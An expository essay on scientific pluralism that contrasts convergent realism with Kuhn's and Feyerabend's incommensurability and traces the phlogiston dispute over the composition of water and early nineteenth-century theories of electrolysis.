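# Scientific Pluralism as a Third Option between Convergence and Incommensurability

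## Convergence, incommensurability and the pluralist answer

In the philosophy of science, scientific pluralism is the view that some parts of the world may need several scientific accounts that cannot be merged into one. Pluralists do not consider a field backward for having several accounts. The position took shape in the late 1970s, after years of argument about whether science is heading towards a single picture of the world.

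Suppose that two communities have studied the same metals, rivers and planets without ever meeting. Both predict eclipses to the minute, build bridges that stand up and make medicines that work. One community might be human and the other a set of machines that formed their own categories from their own measurements. When the two compare their theories, they may find that they have the same science in different notation, as convergent realists expect. Or they may find that neither can state the other's theories in its own terms, which is called incommensurability. Pluralists point to a third possibility, in which both sciences continue and occasionally share results or instruments, but neither absorbs the other.

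### Success as a sign of truth

The handiest statement of convergent realism comes from an opponent. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, pieced the position together from the writings of Hilary Putnam, Richard Boyd and others, while granting that probably no single realist accepted all of it. It has five parts:

1. Theories in the mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer ones are closer to the truth than older ones about the same things.
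2. The terms in these theories refer. Something in the world answers to words such as "atom" and "gene".
3. Later theories preserve the relations and the entities of earlier ones, so that the old theory survives as a limiting case of the new.
4. A new theory should explain why the old one worked, as far as it did work.
5. Together these claims explain why science succeeds, and the success of science is therefore evidence for them.

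The argument for convergence rests mainly on an inference from success. Putnam argued in 1975 that without realism the success of science would be a miracle. If that is right, two successful communities have both identified what is really there, and any disagreement between them is a difference in accuracy that will disappear over time.

Laudan tested the inference against history. He counted a theory as successful if it worked in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He chose this generous standard because a strict one would leave realists with little success to explain. He then added a premise he expected realists to accept, that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were no genes, for example, no theory of genes would be approximately true, however accurate its predictions. Yet many past theories were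 successful even though, according to current science, their central terms refer to nothing. Laudan listed twelve, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the caloric theory of heat and the ether theories of light.

The list is uneven. It includes the humoral theory of medicine, which few people would rank with nineteenth-century optics as a source of predictions. But the optical case is hard to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in an ether, a medium that was supposed to fill all space. Siméon Denis Poisson, intending an objection, worked out that on Fresnel's theory a round disc would cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters found the spot, even though the ether does not exist. According to Laudan, a theory can also fail when it is about real things, as when eighteenth-century atomic chemistry did so badly that most chemists abandoned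 it.

One realist reply is that only some of a successful theory's terms need to refer. Laudan answered that this removes the reason for expecting later theories to preserve the entities of earlier ones, which is the third claim on the list. *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) offers two other replies. The first is that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. The second is that a more liberal account of reference lets those terms refer after all, so that Fresnel's "ether" might count as a name for what physicists now call the electromagnetic field. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* frames it, much of the later debate has been about whether scientists abandon theories whole or whether some parts regularly survive.

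Laudan's cases are theories that followed one another, and a realist can fairly point out that everyone eventually gave up the ether, which looks much like convergence. So two successful communities may still come to agree, but the history shows that their success doesn't guarantee it.

### No common measure

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it describes lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962 two philosophers applied the word to scientific theories. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used it to describe what happens when a scientific community replaces one paradigm, the theory, methods and standards it works with, with another. Feyerabend (1962), in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, applied it more narrowly, to the concepts of very general theories.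 Between them they described differences in meaning, problems and standards, which it helps to distinguish.

Differences of meaning arise because scientists learn a term together with the theory that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which included the sun but not the earth for followers of Ptolemy, and the earth but not the sun for followers of Copernicus. Kuhn's main example was mass. Textbooks derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by adding the condition that (v/c)², the square of the ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light, is very small. For a car travelling at 30 metres a second, it is about 10⁻¹⁴. The resulting equations have the same form as Newton's, but Kuhn objected that their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's is convertible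 with energy. The derivation explains why Newton's laws work, and Kuhn thought it justified a driver in acting as if the universe were Newtonian, but he denied that it yields Newton's theory as a limiting case of Einstein's.

Feyerabend chose an example in which the numbers match exactly but the derivation still fails, which challenges any realist who feels that matching numbers are preservation enough. His target was reduction, the derivation of one theory from another, after which the derived theory adds nothing independent. In a simple reduction, the rule that potatoes take longer to boil in the mountains follows from physics, because thinner air lowers the boiling point of water. Reductionists hoped to derive social theories from psychological ones, psychological theories from biological ones, and so on down to particle physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific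 Pluralism* (2021) describes.

Feyerabend's example was a medieval theory of why a thrown stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand. In this theory, the hand gives the stone an inner pushing force, its impetus, which the air and the stone's weight gradually use up. In empty space nothing would use it up, so the stone would move at a constant speed forever, the same motion that Newton's first law describes. The size of the impetus is mass times velocity, mv, which is also Newton's momentum. But impetus is supposed to cause the motion, while momentum results from it. Impetus cannot be a Newtonian force either, because under Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a body at constant velocity is zero, and its impetus is not. The remaining option is to assume, as a fact about nature, that impetus is present wherever there is momentum, but in Newton's physics a body in steady motion needs nothing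 to push it. Feyerabend concluded that nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms or reduce the old law to the new one.

Communities can also differ over which problems a science has to solve. In the nineteenth century, designing a mechanical medium to carry light waves was a standard task for able physicists. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gave no account of such a medium and made one harder to find. Many physicists at first rejected the theory for that reason. Within a few decades, physicists had stopped trying to design a medium and no longer counted the lack of one as a fault in the theory.

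Scientists can also differ over standards, which determine what counts as a solution. Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers accepted only explanations in terms of particles with size, shape and motion, pushing on one another. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". By that standard, Newton's gravity, an attraction built into matter, was no better than the doctor's answer, and many readers rejected the theory for that reason. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone had accepted gravity as innate. Einstein explained gravity in the twentieth century, and the old demand for an explanation became respectable again. Kuhn took such reversals as evidence that standards do not simply improve with time.

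When a science's problems and standards shift, it can lose solutions it once had. Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier explained why metals are so alike by saying that they all contained a fiery principle called phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no explanation for the likeness, and for much of the nineteenth century nobody faulted a chemical theory for leaving the qualities of compounds unexplained. Later commentators gave the name Kuhn loss to cases where a new theory leaves unsolved a problem that the old one had solved. The loss need not be permanent. With quantum mechanics, chemists went back to explaining the colours and other qualities of substances, and did so very well.

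Incommensurable theories can still be compared, although many early readers thought otherwise. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, yet the diagonal is visibly longer. Feyerabend's illustration was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Scientists had long known of it but had not seen it as a threat to classical thermodynamics, a theory of heat that makes no mention of molecules. Einstein then used the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, to make quantitative predictions about the grains' random movement, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed them. "Temperature" and "entropy" have different meanings in the two theories, so on Feyerabend's account no prediction from one could formally contradict a prediction from the other. The kinetic theory gained support because it predicted something that its rival could not explain. Hasok Chang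 (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, finds the general point plausible, though he allows that the historical details could be disputed.

A person can understand a theory without being able to translate it into the terms of another. As a graduate student, Kuhn found Aristotle's physics absurd until he saw that the word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. He had learned Aristotle's terms the way a person can learn a second language, without a dictionary that matches it to the first.

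### One account or several

Monism is the view that science aims at one complete account of each part of the world. Helen Longino defines it as the view that every natural process has exactly one correct account, and that all the correct accounts fit together into a single consistent whole. Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, compares this view to a boy's excuse in a joke. A teacher asks the boy whether he copied his brother's composition on "My Dog", since the two are identical, and the boy says no, it's the same dog. Chang (2016), in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, hopes people will one day laugh in the same way at the idea that one reality permits only one right theory in each field.

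Relativism is the view that a claim is justified only relative to some set of standards, and that there is no neutral way to rank those sets. For example, slurping noodles is polite at one table and rude at another, and no neutral standard settles which table is right. A relativist about knowledge thinks the same of standards of evidence. Critics have accused pluralists of relativism, as they earlier accused Kuhn. He replied that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, and called himself a convinced believer in scientific progress. But he did not accept that theories draw steadily closer to what is "really there". He thought that Einstein's general relativity is, in some important respects, closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

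Chang prefers to compare whole ways of working, of which theories are only a part. His basic unit is the epistemic activity, a rule-governed set of operations meant to produce or improve knowledge. For example, a nurse weighing a baby zeroes the scale, undresses the child, reads the dial and writes the figure down. A system of practice is a coherent set of such activities that people perform to achieve certain aims. At the baby's clinic, the staff weigh and measure the child, compare the figures with a growth chart and ask about feeding to find out whether the child is thriving. Two systems can therefore differ in what their members do and aim for, as well as in what they believe. Chang uses "pluralism" to mean a commitment to maintain several systems of practice in each field of inquiry.

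For the two communities that have just met, the three answers come to this:

| Answer | Will they agree? | Can each state the other's science in its own terms? | Should one science be dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent realism | Yes, in the end, about what exists as well as what happens | Yes, at least as a limiting case | Yes, though its sound parts live on in the better one |
| Incommensurability, with one paradigm to a field | On some results, but not on what exists or which problems matter | Not fully, though a person can learn both | Yes, unless the field splits into separate specialties |
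| Pluralism | Perhaps in places; neither one's success depends on it | Sometimes not | Not merely because the other succeeds |

The table contains two independent questions, so pluralism is not simply a halfway point between agreement and mutual incomprehension. The first is whether either community can fully state the other's science in its own terms, and the second is whether the field must end up with only one of them. Convergent realists answer yes to both. Kuhn answered no to the first and, for a mature field, yes to the second, so he shares the realists' expectation that a healthy field has one theory at a time. Chang can answer no to both, which means he need not be any closer to the realists on translation than Kuhn was. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, sums up Chang's thesis as the claim that science progresses better by maintaining several incommensurable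 systems of practice in the same discipline, about the same region of nature. Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, describes pluralists as seeking a middle way, in this case between monism and relativism, which is a fair account of what many of them want to avoid.

Chang objects that this expectation does not follow from incommensurability. If Feyerabend's argument works, nobody can use Newton's theory and keep the concept of impetus, because using that concept means accepting laws that Newton's physics contradicts. This limits what a single account can contain, but a discipline can still contain several accounts. Feyerabend himself wanted to keep rival theories because he thought that reducing them to one would leave the remaining theory with less empirical content. Chang sees no reason why Kuhn needed to give the ruling paradigm a monopoly. A community can pursue its own paradigm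 as single-mindedly as Kuhn wished, provided that it does not suppress others. Chang thinks it needs protection and autonomy, which it can have without dominating the field.

For a pluralist, Kuhn loss is avoidable. Kuhn regarded it as an expected by-product of progress, but Chang asks why anyone has to accept it, since chemists who lost their explanation of why metals are alike by discarding a theory might have kept the theory instead. A convergent realist will answer that an explanation based on a substance that does not exist was no great loss. But the ether does not exist either, and the prediction of the bright spot came from a theory of the ether. The two sides disagree about what a discarded theory could still have done for the people who gave it up, and Chang relies most on the eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston and the composition of water.

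## The composition of water, 1766–1791

In the 1760s chemists still considered water an element. Pierre-Joseph Macquer, who wrote the leading textbook of the day, listed the elements as earth, air, water and fire, much as the ancient Greeks had. By 1791 a growing number of chemists held that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Their opponents knew the same experiments, and had often been the first to perform them, but explained the results with phlogiston.

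### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl and his followers thought that the heat and light of a burning log came from a fiery substance hidden in the wood. Stahl named it phlogiston, after the Greek word for "combustible". According to their theory, phlogiston escapes as the log burns and leaves ash behind. The theory also held that a candle under a glass jar soon goes out because the air in the jar can hold only a limited amount of phlogiston. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017) note in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* that Stahl also thought plants removed phlogiston from the atmosphere.

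The theory worked best for metals. Many metals turn into a dull, crumbly powder when heated in air. Chemists called the powder a calx and the process calcination; rust is a calx of iron. They thought calcination was a kind of burning, in which the metal loses its phlogiston. If so, putting the phlogiston back should restore the metal. Charcoal burns almost entirely away, so they took it to be rich in phlogiston, and smelters had been heating ores with it for centuries. Stahl described the same process on a small scale. When ash formed on molten tin, he stirred in a little oil or tallow, and the ash became tin again.

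A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which fitted badly with the theory that the metal had lost phlogiston. In 1772 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight this way. He suggested that phlogiston is lighter than air and buoys a metal up, as a cork tied to a stone makes the stone seem lighter under water. The idea did not catch on, and by the 1780s the leading phlogiston chemists accepted that a metal takes something in as it gives off its phlogiston.

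Antoine Lavoisier began with the same problem. In Paris in 1772, he burned phosphorus and sulphur under a glass and found that they gained weight while the volume of air around them shrank. Kusch follows Lavoisier's thinking through three sealed notes he left with the French Academy. In the first, Lavoisier proposed that burning phosphorus absorbs air. In the second, he added that it releases phlogiston at the same time, and in the third, he suggested that one could explain everything without phlogiston.

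### Two new airs, 1766 and 1774

Chemists then called every gas an "air". In *Three Papers, Containing Experiments on Factitious Air* (1766), Cavendish studied gases that other bodies hold in a fixed state until a chemist releases them. When he dissolved zinc, iron or tin in dilute acid, it gave off a gas that burned readily when mixed with common air. He called this gas inflammable air and estimated that it was 7 to 11 times lighter than common air (hydrogen is in fact about 14 times lighter). He thought that the metal released its phlogiston when the acid attacked it. He seems to have thought for a time that the gas was phlogiston itself, although Blumenthal and Ladyman find his wording ambiguous.

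Lavoisier had no good alternative until the 1780s, when he decided that water was a compound. He could then say that the gas came from the water in the dilute acid (Jungnickel and McCormmach, *Air and Water*, 2016). The metal takes the oxygen from the water, and the hydrogen escapes.

The English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley produced the second gas in August 1774. He put some red calx of mercury in a small glass vessel filled with mercury, stood the vessel upside down in a basin of mercury, and focused sunlight on the calx with a burning lens. The calx turned back into liquid mercury and gave off a gas. To test how good the gas was for breathing, Priestley mixed it over water with nitrous air (nitric oxide). The two form brown fumes that dissolve in the water, and the more the volume shrinks, the better the air. By this test, the new gas was four to five times better than common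 air.

Priestley reasoned that things burned so well in this gas because it contained very little phlogiston and had room for more, so he named it dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier repeated the experiment and concluded that the gas was a part of the atmosphere that mercury absorbs when it turns into a calx, and that the calx releases when strongly heated. He later called it oxygen, meaning "acid-former", because he believed that all acids contained it.

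No charcoal had touched the calx, so a phlogiston chemist had to explain where the mercury got its phlogiston. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish pharmacist who had isolated the same gas by 1772 but did not publish until 1777, thought that heat was a compound of phlogiston and this gas, fine enough to pass through glass. On his account, the calx took the phlogiston from the heat and released the gas. By 1790, according to a chemist of the time quoted by Blumenthal and Ladyman, nobody still accepted that part of Scheele's theory.

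Chang presents the discovery of oxygen as a success for phlogiston, since Priestley was trying to make a dephlogisticated form of air when he found it. But in *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air* (1775), Priestley himself presented it as a striking example of how much more science owes to chance than to design.

### Water from a spark, 1781

In the spring of 1781 Priestley's colleague John Warltire used an electric spark to explode a mixture of inflammable air and common air. He reported that the closed vessel lost weight and that dew formed on the glass. Cavendish repeated the experiment that summer and also saw the dew. But in a globe holding about a litre and a half, he never found a weight loss of more than a fifth of a grain (13 milligrams), and usually found none.

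Cavendish then varied the proportions and reported in *Experiments on Air* (1784) that 423 measures of inflammable air were nearly enough to use up the active part of 1,000 measures of common air. After the explosion, the remaining gas filled a little over four-fifths of the volume of the common air. The explosion had therefore consumed about 200 measures of common air and about twice that volume of inflammable air, which is close to the modern ratio of hydrogen to oxygen in water. To collect more of the dew, he burned about 32 litres of inflammable air with two and a half times as much common air and led the product through a glass tube eight feet long. Nearly nine grams of liquid condensed. It had no taste or smell, left no sediment when he boiled it away, and "seemed pure water".

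When Cavendish used dephlogisticated air in place of common air, the water sometimes came out acid. It took him a long series of trials to find out why. The acid appeared only when there was too little inflammable air to use up the dephlogisticated air, whether he had made the latter from mercury or from plant leaves. In the decisive test, he added some phlogisticated air (nitrogen) on purpose, which in one pair of trials made the liquid about three times as acid. He concluded that the acid came from nitrogen left in the gases as an impurity, and that the pure gases would produce only water.

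He did not conclude that he had put water together from two simpler things. On the view he preferred, dephlogisticated air is water that lacks its phlogiston, and inflammable air is water with phlogiston added. When they meet, the excess in one makes up the deficit in the other. If W stands for water and φ for phlogiston, the reaction is

(W + φ) + (W − φ) → 2W

whereas Lavoisier came to write, in effect,

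hydrogen + oxygen → water.

Cavendish considered the simpler idea that inflammable air is pure phlogiston but rejected it. Common air draws phlogiston out of nitrous air without heating, but it combines with inflammable air only at red heat. If inflammable air were pure phlogiston, he could not explain why common air would take phlogiston from another substance in the cold but not combine with it when it was free.

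Lavoisier had not expected burning inflammable air to produce water. He thought oxygen made acids, so he had looked for an acid when he burned the gas in 1777 and again in 1781–82, as Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010). In June 1783 Cavendish's assistant, Charles Blagden, told him in Paris about the English results. By Cavendish's account, Lavoisier found it hard to believe that nearly all of the two gases could turn into water until he had tried the experiment himself.

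### Calx of lead and a red-hot gun barrel, 1783–1785

Meanwhile, Priestley's *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air*, presented to the Royal Society on 26 June 1783, identified inflammable air as phlogiston. If he was right, a calx heated in the gas should absorb it and become metal. He put calx of lead in a jar of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with a burning lens. The calx turned into lead, and the water rose in the jar as the gas disappeared. Priestley thought he had observed the calx absorbing phlogiston.

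This troubled Lavoisier until he heard about the water Cavendish had produced. He then proposed that the heated calx gives up oxygen, which joins the inflammable air to make water, and that in Priestley's apparatus this water had run down into the trough. He added that the calx must lose weight as it becomes metal, and that the missing weight must be in the water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, where any water would be visible, and found some.

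The water did not settle the matter. Priestley dropped the claim that inflammable air was pure phlogiston and adopted Cavendish's view that it was water combined with phlogiston. On this account, the calx was a metal that had lost phlogiston and gained water. When heated in inflammable air, the calx took phlogiston from the gas and released its water, and what remained of the gas was also water. Both sides could therefore explain the lead, the water and the disappearance of the gas.

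So far chemists had only made water, and Lavoisier wanted to decompose it. He passed steam through a red-hot iron gun barrel and collected inflammable air and some unchanged water at the far end. *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain* (Stewart, 2012) dates his first attempt to 1784, and he repeated the experiment in 1785 as part of a large public demonstration. Lavoisier held that the iron had retained the oxygen and released the hydrogen. The barrel's gain in weight plus the weight of the gas equalled the weight of the water that had disappeared. He announced that one pound of water contained 0.86866273 pound of oxygen and 0.13133727 pound of hydrogen.

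The modern figures are about 0.889 for oxygen and 0.111 for hydrogen. Lavoisier's ratio of oxygen to hydrogen was 6.6 to 1 instead of about 8 to 1, and his share of hydrogen was nearly a fifth too high. His measurements did not justify eight decimal places, but the result convinced many of those who saw it.

The experiment did not convince the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, who noticed that only one gas came out of the barrel. He replied that the iron had taken up whole water and released its own phlogiston as inflammable air. He also used one of Lavoisier's tables against him, which ranked charcoal above iron in how strongly it attracts oxygen. Charcoal should therefore decompose water more easily than iron does. Yet boiling water with charcoal gives no inflammable air, while iron and water give some even at ordinary temperatures. Kirwan inferred that the gas came out of the iron.

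### Translating between the two chemistries

Cavendish gave a rule for translating between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's. Adding dephlogisticated air to a body, he wrote, comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water. He used this rule to explain the main phenomena in Lavoisier's terms and found that those terms worked about as well as his own.

| Modern name | In phlogiston terms, after Cavendish (1784) | In Lavoisier's terms |
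|---|---|---|
| Oxygen gas | Dephlogisticated air: water without its phlogiston | Oxygen combined with caloric |
| Hydrogen gas | Inflammable air: water with added phlogiston | Hydrogen combined with caloric |
| Water | An element, on the usual reading | A compound of hydrogen and oxygen |
| Nitrogen gas | Phlogisticated air: nitrous acid with phlogiston | Azote combined with caloric |
| Metal | A body containing phlogiston | A simple substance |
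| Metal oxide | Calx: metal that has lost phlogiston and gained water | Metal combined with oxygen |
| Sulphur | Vitriolic (sulphuric) acid with phlogiston | A simple substance |
| Heat | Probably not a substance | Caloric, a weightless fluid |

A chemist could use the table to follow a recipe from the other camp. It is less useful for finding out what things consist of, since one side's simple substances are often the other's compounds. Sulphur is the clearest case: Lavoisier thought sulphuric acid was composed of sulphur and oxygen, whereas Cavendish thought sulphur was composed of the acid and phlogiston.

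Water is a harder case because historians disagree about what Cavendish meant. In one passage he wrote that water "consists of dephlogisticated air united to phlogiston", which sounds like a compound. His Victorian biographer George Wilson read it that way and credited him with discovering the composition of water. The historian William Brock thinks Cavendish kept water simple and treated the two gases as altered forms of it. Jungnickel and McCormmach think we can probably never be certain. Brock's reading fits better with Cavendish's preferred account of inflammable air, in which the gas already contains water and so can hardly be an ingredient of water.

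Phlogiston itself has no fixed equivalent in Lavoisier's column. When a calx becomes a metal, "add phlogiston" translates as "remove oxygen and add water". Blumenthal and Ladyman show that the phrase needs other translations elsewhere in Cavendish's paper. It means "remove oxygen and water" when nitrous acid becomes nitrogen, and only "remove oxygen" when nitrous fumes become nitrous air. They conclude that the theory was inconsistent. Chang sees no contradictions in it, but his view is easier to defend for water and metals than for the acids.

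In the other direction, Lavoisier's caloric has no counterpart in Cavendish, who thought heat was probably not a substance. Lavoisier needed caloric to explain fire. He held that oxygen gas is a base combined with caloric, and that when something burns, the base joins the fuel and the caloric escapes as heat. The heat of a fire therefore comes from the air, not the wood. Caloric and light headed the table of simple substances in his 1789 textbook. Contemporaries knew of exceptions, such as gunpowder, which burns without air by using oxygen already in a solid, and charcoal, which gives off plenty of heat when it burns even though its product is another gas. Chemists later gave up caloric as well, and it is on Laudan's list of successful theories about things that do not exist.

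### What each side wanted from chemistry

Chang (2012), in *Water*, describes the two systems as incommensurable in their methods, that is, in their problems and standards.

Phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier shared some problems. Priestley, in *Experiments and Observations Relating to Air and Water* (1785), called it a great object among philosophers to find out what becomes of the air that disappears when things burn, and Cavendish was trying to find this out with his spark experiments. Phlogiston chemists also wanted to know why metals resemble one another and where the heat and light of a flame come from, while Lavoisier wanted to know where the weight goes, what makes an acid, and how heat turns solids into liquids and gases. Chang cites the historian Douglas Allchin's finding that many chemists later used both theories, oxygen for questions of weight and phlogiston for what we would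 now call energy.

Lavoisier's standards required the weights before and after a reaction to balance and the whole of chemistry to fit one consistent scheme. He also treated any substance that nobody had yet broken down as an element. He complained that phlogiston was a "veritable Proteus", whose defenders gave it weight or let it pass through glass whenever they needed to. Priestley, at least until 1786, professed to prefer facts to systems, and he reported whatever he observed. In one experiment he passed nitrous vapour into distilled water, which grew warm, sparkled, and turned blue and then slowly green. Chang says that Lavoisier and his colleagues simply dismissed such observations.

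Chemists on both sides made measurements, and Cavendish's were at least as careful as Lavoisier's, although in these papers he worked mostly with volumes. Cavendish kept phlogiston because he thought it explained things at least as well as Lavoisier's theory and doubted that chemists could easily find an experiment to decide between the two.

Another argument for phlogiston carried some weight with Cavendish, though he admitted that it might not persuade others. Plants burn to water and a couple of gases. If they lose phlogiston in burning, they are more complex than these products. Lavoisier thought they gained oxygen instead, which would make them simpler than the products, and Cavendish found it odd that the simpler substances should be so endlessly varied. He also objected that not every acid behaved as if it contained oxygen, and correctly gave the example of marine acid, now called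 hydrochloric acid, which contains none.

Cavendish disliked the new names too. In 1787 Lavoisier and three colleagues, including Guyton, published a system that named substances by their composition. Cavendish wrote to Blagden that nothing did more to fix a theory in learners' minds than basing all the names they used on it. He argued that if every chemist with a theory did the same, nobody could follow a book without first learning its author's theory. He expected the fashion to pass.

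### Kirwan lays down his arms

Kirwan had the most developed phlogiston theory of the late 1780s. Unlike Cavendish, he held that inflammable air was phlogiston itself, so phlogiston could be collected in a jar and weighed. He also held that phlogiston and dephlogisticated air combine to form fixed air (carbon dioxide), and that the fixed air in a calx accounts for its extra weight. But Cavendish had combined the same two gases and got water. Kirwan answered that they form water at high temperatures and fixed air at lower ones. Cavendish disputed this in print in 1784, pointing out that Kirwan could not recover any inflammable air from fixed air.

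Kirwan set out his case in his *Essay on Phlogiston* of 1787. Within a year Marie-Anne Lavoisier had translated it into French, and her husband and his allies had answered it chapter by chapter. Lavoisier's main reply was that fixed air is charcoal combined with oxygen, so no mixture of hydrogen and oxygen could produce it. Kirwan went on defending his theory in a new edition in 1789. In 1791 he wrote in French to Lavoisier's colleague Claude-Louis Berthollet, "At last I lay down my arms and abandon phlogiston". He said he knew of no clear experiment in which pure inflammable air had produced fixed air, and without one he could not maintain that metals and sulphur contained phlogiston, so he promised to refute his own book.

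His reason did not apply to Cavendish's theory, in which the two gases make only water. But Cavendish may already have abandoned phlogiston. Kirwan told Guyton in April 1787 that Cavendish had done so, and in 1788 Cavendish was the first to sign the certificate proposing Lavoisier as a foreign member of the Royal Society. Neither fact shows that he accepted Lavoisier's chemistry as a whole.

In *Experiments and Observations Relating to the Principle of Acidity* (1788), Priestley reported that chemists now generally accepted that water consists of two airs. He had at first agreed, but he now rejected this view because he got some acid whenever he exploded the two airs with proper care. He had concluded that their union must produce an acid and not water alone. He answered his critics in *Objections to the Experiments and Observations relating to the Principle of Acidity* (1789) and repeated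 this reason. Cavendish had traced the acid to nitrogen in 1784.

By 1791, therefore, opinion was moving towards Lavoisier but was not settled. Berthollet had sided with him in 1785, the first French chemist to do so, and Joseph Black in Edinburgh soon gave up phlogiston too. But the English chemist William Nicholson wrote in 1790 that the two hypotheses were equally probable, and in Paris Jean-Claude Delamétherie, the editor of a leading scientific journal, still sided with Priestley. Chang, who thinks chemists dropped phlogiston too soon, lists 24 people who resisted Lavoisier's system or stayed neutral after 1789. The list overstates the resistance at that date. It includes Macquer, Scheele and the Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman, who had died before 1789. It also includes Humphry Davy and Johann Wilhelm Ritter, who later argued that water was an element, but both were under sixteen in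 1791. Chemists' language changed more slowly than their opinions. In a letter of 1794 Blagden, by then a convert, described an apparatus with a "dephlogisticated dog" inside it, then crossed out the adjective and wrote "oxygenated".

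## Electrolysis and the formula of water, 1800–1860s

Lavoisier's red-hot gun barrel had released hydrogen but no oxygen, so Kirwan could say that the hydrogen came from the iron. An experiment that produced both gases from water would be harder to explain away. In 1800 William Nicholson, who ten years earlier had called the two theories of water equally probable, helped perform such an experiment. Chemists argued for the rest of the century about how it worked, and those who accepted that water was a compound did not agree on its formula until the 1860s.

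### Two gases at two wires

On 20 March 1800 the Italian physicist Alessandro Volta wrote to the Royal Society about the first battery, a pile of copper and zinc discs with wet card between them. Joseph Banks showed the letter to colleagues before the Society had heard it, and Nicholson and the London surgeon Anthony Carlisle hurried to build a pile. The Electrochemical Society recounts that they put drops of water on the top disc to improve the contact and were surprised to see bubbles. They then ran wires from both ends of the pile into water. Hydrogen bubbled up at one wire, and oxygen combined with the metal of the other. With gold or platinum wires, which resist oxidation, the oxygen also came off as a gas.

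Two Dutchmen had split water with electricity more than a decade earlier. According to *The electrolysis of water* (2023), the Amsterdam merchant Adriaan Paets van Troostwijk and his friend Johan Rudolph Deiman, a doctor, sent discharges from a friction machine between two gold wires a short distance apart in a tube of water. Nicholson's wires were almost two inches apart, and the distance puzzled him.

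When electricity decomposed water, hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, and nobody could see anything crossing the water between them. If the electricity was breaking up a particle of water next to one wire, both gases should have appeared there. Chang calls this the distance problem. Later experimenters widened the gap to as much as three feet and still got the two gases. Mapping Ignorance's *Is Water H₂O?* describes an experiment in which Humphry Davy put the water in separate gold cups joined only by moist asbestos, and the products still appeared far apart. In 1801 Davy called such facts "totally incommensurable with the usually received theory of chemistry". Chang's chapter *Electrolysis* (2012) points out that this was 160 years before Kuhn and Feyerabend took up the word.

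Johann Wilhelm Ritter, in Germany, concluded that the current was not splitting water at all. He thought it was making two new substances:

water + negative electricity → hydrogen

water + positive electricity → oxygen

On this view, water is again an element, and nothing has to cross the gap because each gas forms where its own kind of electricity enters the water. If negative electricity is phlogiston, Ritter's scheme also matches Cavendish's account of the two gases. Priestley, then near the end of his life, likewise believed that the two gases formed independently, and reported that covering the water with oil stopped the production of hydrogen. Most chemists by then followed Lavoisier and dismissed Ritter's theory, but nobody at the time conclusively refuted it.

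### Grotthuss's chain

The most popular answer came from Theodor Grotthuss, who was about twenty and living in Italy. Morton-Collings and Compton (2026), in *Theodor Grotthuss*, relate that a British physician, William Thomson, had given him a version of Volta's pile. In a memoir of 1806 Grotthuss pictured a row of water molecules stretching from one wire to the other. Each molecule has a positive hydrogen part and a negative oxygen part, so the molecules line up like small magnets, with their hydrogen towards the negative wire. Four molecules, drawn for simplicity with one atom of each element, look like this:

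negative wire | HO HO HO HO | positive wire

When the current starts, the following happens:

1. The negative wire pulls the hydrogen off the nearest molecule, neutralises its charge and releases it as gas.
2. The oxygen left behind takes the hydrogen of the second molecule, and the two form new water.
3. The second molecule's oxygen takes the hydrogen of the third, and so on along the row.
4. The last oxygen has no hydrogen left to take. The positive wire neutralises it, and it escapes as gas.

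The row now looks like this:

negative wire | H OH OH OH O | positive wire

The three new molecules face the wrong way, so the wires' attraction and repulsion turn them round, and the process starts again.

The escaping hydrogen and oxygen thus come from different molecules at opposite ends of the row, and no atom moves further than the next molecule. *The fundamental laws of electrolytic conduction*, a nineteenth-century memoir, quotes Grotthuss's thought experiment about a current circulating in a closed ring of water without metal. Every particle would break up and recombine, but the ring "would nevertheless always remain water".

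### A standard experiment without a standard theory

The experiment itself soon became routine. By 1805, according to Teylers Museum's catalogue of instruments, a London dealer was selling an apparatus for 12 shillings and sixpence that decomposed water and collected the gases separately. Experimenters also used such devices to measure a battery's power by how much water it decomposed in a given time, which they could do without knowing how the gases reached the wires.

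In *Experimental Researches in Electricity* (1833), Faraday found that nearly all writers on electrolysis accepted the same general facts. A current separates a substance into its parts, which appear at distant poles, each part at a particular pole. The writers disagreed about the cause. Grotthuss and Davy thought that molecules broke up and recombined all along the path. Jean-Baptiste Biot and Auguste de la Rive thought they broke up only near the poles, and de la Rive supposed that the current from the positive pole combined with hydrogen and carried it across the liquid. Faraday found Davy's account so general that probably a dozen different mechanisms would fit it.

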